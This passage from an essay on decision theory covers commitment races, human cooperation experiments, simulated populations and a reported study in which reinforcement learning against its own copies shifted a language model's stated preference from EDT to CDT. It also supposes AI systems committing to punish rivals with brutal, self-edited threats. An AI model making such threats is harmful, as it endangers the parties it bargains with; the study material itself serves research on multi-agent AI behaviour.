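These are the payoffs of chicken again, so moving the decision to an earlier stage has not solved the problem. If a driver thinks the other will commit with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 1 − 11*q* from committing and −*q* from waiting. Committing is better for her if *q* is below 1/10. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit. Each then expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit and both lose 10.

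This calculation treats the other driver's choice as fixed, as CDT does. A driver who uses EDT also has to consider how likely the other driver is to commit given her own choice. If the chance that the other commits is 5% when she waits and 10% when she commits, committing is worth −0.1 to her and waiting −0.05, so she waits. Because a crash is so much worse than any other outcome, a dependence of 0.05 is enough to make her wait, whereas she needs 0.5 to cooperate in the running game. Commitment races are therefore most dangerous when the agents see little connection between their reasoning.

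Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and agents have an incentive to do so early. One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the crash and commit to something more sensible. He replies that working out what is sensible takes time, and that the agents feel pressure to commit before they have done it. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to resist and punish bullies, but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

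The two standards can easily conflict. Suppose two agents have 100 units to divide, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could hope for. If each agent has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 117, and each believes the other is making an unfair demand that it has committed to punish.

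Kokotajlo adds that brutal threats occur among humans, especially where there is no higher authority, and that an agent who can edit its own code could make them far more credible. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. He says he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he had no way to commit to it.

### A delay before commitments bind

One proposed remedy is a shared register on which every commitment becomes binding only after a waiting period, during which the agent can withdraw. Before the period ends, she sends the register her final decision in an encrypted form that fixes it without revealing it. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment, so she has a reason to keep it secret and can't use it to pressure the other side. Only the agent who registered later may make her decision depend on the other's.

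The proposal's example is a game of chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 10 by going straight alone and loses 20 by swerving alone. One second into the game, Alice registers a commitment to go straight. A second later Bob, who hasn't seen hers, does the same. They would crash without the delay, which gives them a minute to discover the conflict. Because Bob was second, he can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't", so she goes straight and he swerves. Under a further rule, Alice can make her decision depend on a later commitment by Bob. He can then offer to stop, admit that she is braver and pay her 1 if she stops too, which leaves her with 11 and him with −1.

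Alice still benefits from committing quickly, and Bob might go straight anyway to build a reputation for recklessness. But the rules make it much less likely that both lose because neither knew of the other's commitment. Getting everyone to use the register is a harder problem, since an agent who can bind herself elsewhere has a reason to do so before anyone else registers. The register also can't help agents who never communicate and only reason about one another, because they have no common record of who committed first and no way to seal a decision that others may be able to predict.

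### Whether updateless agents escape the race

In February 2024 Soto argued that updatelessness wouldn't prevent such races and might make them worse. A driver who lets her move depend on the other's gives him some control over it, but if she doesn't, she may crash. UDT tells her to use her prior to decide which facts her moves should depend on, but no way of deciding this is right for every prior. She can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use. If that choice depends on what she has learned, others can still exploit it, and if it doesn't, she is still relying on her prior.

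Yudkowsky replied that this picture of agents who are afraid of information didn't match updatelessness as he understood it. An updateless agent responds to what she learns as her earlier self would have wanted. Learning something therefore can't make her abandon her earlier plans, and she has no reason to stay ignorant unless another agent would punish her specifically for knowing something. He thought an agent who did that would lose by it.

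Soto accepted that a UDT agent can learn whatever she likes. His concern was that she has to settle in advance how far her acts should depend on what she learns. Agents with different priors will settle this differently, and their policies may clash. He seems to be right about this. The two drivers who each put *q* at 5% needn't fear learning any fact. Each can plan to read everything about the other and go straight regardless, because that looked best by her prior. Yudkowsky's reply explains why such a driver won't regret her policy by the standard she started with, but two such drivers would still crash.

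Soto also questioned the assumption that very intelligent agents would find some way to coordinate. More intelligence helps an agent beat a human at Go, but it doesn't help the agent beat a copy of itself. Better reasoners may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

One reader suggested that a driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight should still go straight often enough to make him regret committing. With the payoffs above, if she goes straight with probability *x*, he gets 1 − 11*x* on average, which is worse than the 0 he would average by waiting if *x* is above 1/11. At that level she expects about −1.8, compared with −1 if she always swerves, so she loses only about 0.8 if the threat fails to deter him. Soto answered that this works only if the other driver responds to the threat, and that the other driver might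 instead have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from his own.

Another reader proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but update on what they work out by thinking. They would then have no reason to commit before thinking the matter through, but they would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of π they had calculated. Soto doubted that everyone would adopt this rule. An agent that expects its rivals to adapt to whatever they calculate about it may still gain by committing before it calculates anything about them.

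## What people, simulated populations and language models do

A choice to cooperate doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. Someone may pay in a single round because she thinks the other player reasons as she does, because she wants the other player to have the money, or because in ordinary life she usually meets people again. An experiment can separate these explanations only if they lead to different choices.

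### Hofstadter's letter and the Luring Lottery

In 1983 Hofstadter tried his argument on twenty friends. He wrote to each asking for a single move, C or D, to be played against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He asked them to win as much as they could for themselves and not to consult anyone.

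Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Several defectors argued as a causal decision theorist would. Sidney Nagel, for example, decided that his choice couldn't affect anyone else's, so he should treat theirs as fixed. Hofstadter reports three cooperators' reasons, none of which was superrational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled than swindle someone, Charles Brenner didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

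Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against such a group, and defected. As the tickle argument recommends, he treated his inclinations, but not his final choice, as evidence about the others.

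People often assume that others reason as they do but that those others stop a step earlier. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes a Danish newspaper contest in which 19,196 people tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone reasons to the same number, that number must be 0, the only one that equals two-thirds of itself. The winning guess was 21.6, so the average was about 32, and anyone who guessed 0 on superrational grounds would have lost.

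Hofstadter told his friends in his letter that they were all about equally bright. He didn't tell them that everyone would rely on reason alone, and later wished he had. The trial shows that bright people seldom find the argument for themselves, but because of this omission it doesn't show what people do when they accept his premises.

His column also invited anyone to enter a lottery by postcard. People could claim as many entries as they liked by writing down a number, but the prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 readers had thought seriously about the problem. If all of them were superrational, each would roll a die with about 6,667 faces and send in one entry only if a particular face came up. The chance that nobody entered would be 22%, but the prize would average nearly $520,000, or about $52 per reader.

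More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million, and others filled their cards with definitions of numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was largest. The prize was effectively zero. Many who asked for one entry thought they were cooperating, but Hofstadter disagreed. If all 10,000 readers had asked for one entry, the prize would have been $100, and each reader's chance of winning it would have been worth one cent.

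We can't tell from the lottery how many people were superrational, because nearly all of them would have rolled the wrong face and sent nothing. A few wrote to say that they had done this. The others who didn't enter may have done the same, or may not have cared.

Some people defect out of fear rather than greed. The logician Bob Wolf proposed a case in which defecting doesn't exploit anyone. Each of twenty former classmates can push a button to get $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push, while Wolf said he would push without a qualm. If the others choose independently, holding back is better only if each is less than about 11% likely to push. Hofstadter used the term "reverberant doubt" for what can happen when a player notices a slight doubt in herself. She may infer that everyone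 has it, which gives her more reason to doubt, until pushing seems the only sensible choice. Treating one's own thoughts as evidence about others can therefore destroy cooperation as well as support it.

### Similarity and kindness

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that people cooperate when they think the chance that the other player will make the same choice is above a threshold. EDT gives the same threshold, which is 3/4 in the running game and 5/7 in Hofstadter's. In an experiment with 215 undergraduates, Fischer varied both the payoffs and how similar the players seemed to each other. The table gives the share who cooperated.

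| Chance of a match needed | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

Similarity made more difference when the threshold was low, as one would expect if it often raised the perceived chance of a match above 0.63 but seldom above 0.80. In another comparison, though, the effect was larger at the higher threshold, where greater similarity raised cooperation from 40% to 70%, than at the lower one, where it raised cooperation from 67% to 80%. These results are good evidence that people respond to both similarity and payoffs, but weaker evidence that they follow Fischer's exact rule. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* found that after a short encounter with a stranger, people's sense of similarity helped explain their choices in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, and a game in which two people try to meet.

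People also tend to expect others to choose as they do. *Evidential Equilibria* (2015) reviews evidence that most cooperators expect others to cooperate and most defectors expect others to defect. Supporters of each American party similarly overestimate its share of the vote, even when they can see the polls. The habit seems automatic, since giving people another mental task doesn't weaken it, and suppressing it takes effort.

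Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, explains how this could lead a selfish person to cooperate. Whatever she chooses is more likely to be the majority's choice than the minority's. She can therefore predict what others will do if she cooperates and if she defects, and pick the option with the higher expected payoff. This is EDT. People make such predictions more confidently about members of their own group than about outsiders.

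A match between choices and expectations doesn't prove that people reason like this. Someone might first expect others to cooperate and then decide to join them. A better test would be to ask each person for both predictions before she chooses, and check whether the difference between them accounts for her choice.

Kindness is a harder explanation to rule out. Suppose a player gives the other's payoff a weight of *w* compared with her own. In the running game, she cooperates when 2*w* is more than the cost of 1, so *w* must be above 1/2. The threshold for *r* is the same, so a kind player and an EDT player can react to a change in payoffs in the same way. If people are kinder to those who resemble them, they will also react to similarity as EDT players do. In the running game, people who care about others a little over half as much as about themselves do better by cooperating, whatever the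 other player does. Krueger doubts that kindness explains much, because he thinks people would have to care more about others than about themselves for this to be true.

Experimenters can separate evidential reasoning from kindness by telling the player what the other has already done. An EDT player who knows that the other has paid keeps her money, while a kind player still has the same reason to pay. Experimenters can also replace the other player with a machine. *Evidential Equilibria* reports that Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger found evidential reasoning in games between people, but not in games between people and non-humans. This fits the idea that people draw conclusions from their own choices only about others like themselves, though they probably also feel less kindness towards machines.

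Experiments can also fail to distinguish EDT from team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do and then does her part. Andrew Colman and two colleagues gave people games in which each player had three options. One pair of choices was best for the players together, and a different pair was the Nash equilibrium. Most people chose the option that was best for the players together. Krueger pointed out that a selfish player who expects others to choose as she does would also choose that option.

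### Cooperation and the chance of another round

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had a hundred students at the University of California, Irvine, each play 24 repeated games against a robot, which removed both kindness and doubts about the other player as reasons for their choices. The students knew that the robot would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. They also knew δ, the chance of another round. With these payoffs, a player who wanted the most money should have cooperated in every round if δ was above 1/2 and in none if it was below.

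The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round. The figures for human opponents are predictions for inexperienced players, which Duffy and colleagues calculated from a statistical analysis of earlier experiments.

| Chance of another round (δ) | Against the robot | Against another person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 45.5% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 56% |

When another round is unlikely, people cooperate far more with each other than with a robot. Kindness and evidential reasoning could both contribute to this 36-point gap, but the comparison can't separate their effects. When another round is likely, people cooperate less with each other than with a robot, presumably because they can't be sure that a person will cooperate in return. A theory based only on δ would not predict either difference.

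The students also made mistakes that neither kindness nor similarity can explain. They started by cooperating in 48% of games, though this was worthwhile in only a third. About half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, although the robot was certain to defect from then on. Many also started by cooperating and later defected, perhaps because they thought the game was about to end, even though δ never changed within a game. Students who scored better on a test of careful reasoning were less likely to make the first mistake but more likely to make the second. Similar mistakes probably explain some of the cooperation and defection in other experiments.

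### Populations of simulated agents

Topper compared decision procedures by having them compete in a simulated population of 10,000 agents. The population began with equal numbers of agents who always cooperated, always defected, or followed FDT. The defectors stood in for CDT agents. The payoffs were those of the running game multiplied by 3, plus 4. Before choosing, each agent saw a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time. In each generation, the agents met at random 100 times. Then 1% reproduced, 1% died, and 0.1% changed to a random type. High earners were the most likely to reproduce, and low earners were the most likely to die.

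An FDT agent defects if the signal shows either of the other types, since their choices don't depend on hers. If it shows FDT, there is a 90% chance that the other is an FDT agent, and a 90% chance that such an agent recognises her as one too. The other is then 81 percentage points more likely to cooperate if her procedure returns "cooperate" for this signal. This is well above 1/2, so she cooperates. In the units of the running game, FDT agents averaged 0.93 in the first generation, defectors 0.70 and constant cooperators −0.30. FDT later dominated the population.

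When signals were right at most 60% of the time, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They started to win when accuracy reached about 65%. A calculation that is not Topper's gives nearly the same figure. Suppose the constant cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common. With accuracy *a*, an agent who looks like an FDT agent is one with probability 2*a*/(1 + *a*), and recognises the player with probability *a*. Cooperating is worthwhile when 2*a*²/(1 + *a*) is more than 1/2, which requires *a* above 0.64.

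FDT also took over when CDT agents were a large majority at the start, but only with mutation. Topper concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion, though without mutation CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. While FDT agents were rare, they defected because they seldom met each other, so they earned no more than CDT agents. Mutation still increased their numbers because it turned agents into every type at the same rate, which always favours a rare type. Higher earnings helped FDT only after it had become common.

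The result also depends on a signal that nobody can fake. Suppose a new type looked exactly like an FDT agent but always defected. In a population of FDT agents with 90% accurate signals, it would average 1.8 in the running game, while the FDT agents averaged 0.9. It would spread until the signal was worthless. An agent that simply paid anyone who looked like its own type would have done just as well as an FDT agent, since selection depends only on what agents do.

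Topper ran a second simulation using Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which held 10,000 and 1,000. The predictor was right 99% of the time, so FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT took over so quickly that starting with only CDT agents made no difference after 200 generations. He left out EDT because he considered it unpopular and flawed. This game might have shown a difference between EDT and FDT, because an EDT agent who saw a full box would take both, as CDT does. In the first game, EDT and FDT could have behaved alike.

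Agents can also cooperate when they have much less information about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and others study games in which each player submits a policy whose only input is one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. In a simple version, each policy cooperates if the number is below a threshold its player chose. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

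If both players choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so her policy cooperates 80% of the time and the other player's 90%. In the running game, she saves 0.2 by cooperating less often and loses 0.2 because the other player also cooperates less often, so she gains nothing. If cooperating gave the other player 3 instead of 2, she would lose 0.1 overall. Her cooperation falls twice as fast as the other player's, so again the benefit must be at least twice the cost for her to have no reason to lower her threshold. As in a program game, even a CDT agent can have this reason to cooperate.

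With a suitable measure of difference, a folk theorem also holds for policies like these, which would leave the usual problem of choosing among many equilibria. But Oesterheld and others also prove that, in games like the running game, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats them alike and meets a few other natural conditions.

An equilibrium in which agents cooperate with similar opponents can be hard to find by training. In one experiment, two neural networks played a more complicated version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player got −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. From random starting points, they generally ended up defecting against each other, and none of the 26 runs ended in cooperation. Neither network had a reason to start cooperating with similar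 opponents, because a network gains from doing so only if its opponent already does the same.

In 28 other runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks. It learned to cooperate with the copies and defect against the rest. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of these runs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully after practising with copies, but soon became less cooperative. Practice against random opponents may not prepare a network well to meet one that has learned to exploit others.

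### Training a language model to play its copies

In 2026 researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. They wrote 32 prompts that described the game without naming it. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold or slash their prices, and both are the same model reading the same text. Half the prompts used the payoffs of the running game. In the other half, a lone defector got 10 instead of 2.

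Kimi was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. Training made answers with grades above the group's average more likely and those with grades below it less likely. In the running game, if *k* of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperator meets *k* − 1 cooperators and 16 − *k* defectors, so its grade is (2*k* − 17)/15. A defector meets *k* cooperators, so its grade is 2*k*/15.

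| Answers that cooperate | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Defectors always score 17/15 more than cooperators in the same group. Most of this gap is the points a cooperator gives up by cooperating. The rest arises because a cooperator doesn't play against itself, so it meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. Training therefore makes defection more likely in any mixed group, even as the average score falls from 1 towards 0. The average is highest when everyone cooperates, but every answer then gets the average score, so training doesn't reinforce cooperation. If one answer defects, it scores above the average and training reinforces it.

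The training did not teach Kimi to choose badly by every acausal standard. Copies of a language model share the same probability of cooperating, but each draws its answer separately. If Kimi knew that probability exactly, it would learn nothing more about the copy's answer from its own, and *r* would be 0. If it thought every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, *r* would be 1/3, still too low for EDT to recommend cooperating in the running game. An agent that chose one probability for all its copies would cooperate every time in that game. If the payoff for lone defection were 10 instead, the agent would cooperate only 9/16 of the time, for an average payoff of about 2.5, compared with 1 if all the copies always cooperated.

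After 70 steps of training, Kimi had learned to defect, and its views about decision theory had changed too. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also used DTBench, a set of questions published by Oesterheld and others in 2024, which tests how well models understand decision theories and, in a separate section of 130 questions, which theory they agree with. In that section, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Others involved predictors, groups of people or abstract questions, so the change extended well beyond the trained games. Kimi still correctly answered nearly 90% of the questions that test understanding, which suggests that its preferences had changed more than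 its grasp of the theories.

The change depended on how the researchers asked. Before training, Kimi called cooperating with a twin irrational in 0 of 20 attempts, and afterwards it did so in 18 of 20. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommended irrational behaviour in the same game, it still said no every time, often concluding, like the site's users, that cooperating was rational. A model can evidently learn to favour CDT in one context while still arguing the opposite in another.

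The researchers present this as a demonstration that such a shift can happen, not as an estimate of its likely size in practice. They designed the games to make the effect easy to produce. Developers are unlikely to train their products on games this close to a twin prisoner's dilemma, and the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and less consistent in more varied games with many agents. But developers may train models far more on those varied games. They might also be able to reverse the effect by training models directly on the decision theory they want. Some stronger models start from a very different position. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100.

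### Repeated selection is not a repeated game

Kimi gave about 36,000 answers during training, but it never played a repeated game. Each answer was a single round played by a copy that remembered no earlier answers, and nobody could retaliate against it later. When the students who faced a robot defected, they did worse themselves in later rounds. In Kimi's training, a defecting answer got a high grade at once, and later answers did worse because they faced more defectors. More rounds of this kind give the training more time to spread whichever answers get the best grades, but they don't give anyone a reason to cooperate.

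Which procedure spreads therefore depends on the opponents it meets and the procedures it competes with. Topper's agents didn't remember earlier rounds either, but their signals let FDT agents cooperate mainly with one another. Kimi's cooperating and defecting answers faced almost the same opponents, and the training compared them only within their group. As in Neal's example of two groups, that comparison can favour defectors even when cooperators earn more across the whole population. EDT uses the population-wide comparison, so an agent could have good reason to cooperate by EDT's standard and still lose out under this kind of selection.

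The researchers suggest remedies that they have not yet tested. A developer could train the model to pick the policy that it would selfishly want all its copies to follow. In the running game, the model would then always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector got 4 instead of 2, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. The answers that defected would get above-average grades, so the model could drift towards always defecting. The researchers propose giving the model an outside source of random numbers so that it can keep to 75%. Even then, the answers that cooperated would get lower grades, so training might teach the model to ignore the numbers.

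Alternatively, the developer could tell the model to use CDT during these games, hoping it would associate defecting with the instruction and return to its earlier views once the instruction was removed. This could make matters worse if the model would otherwise have cooperated every time, because the instruction would introduce defections for training to reinforce.
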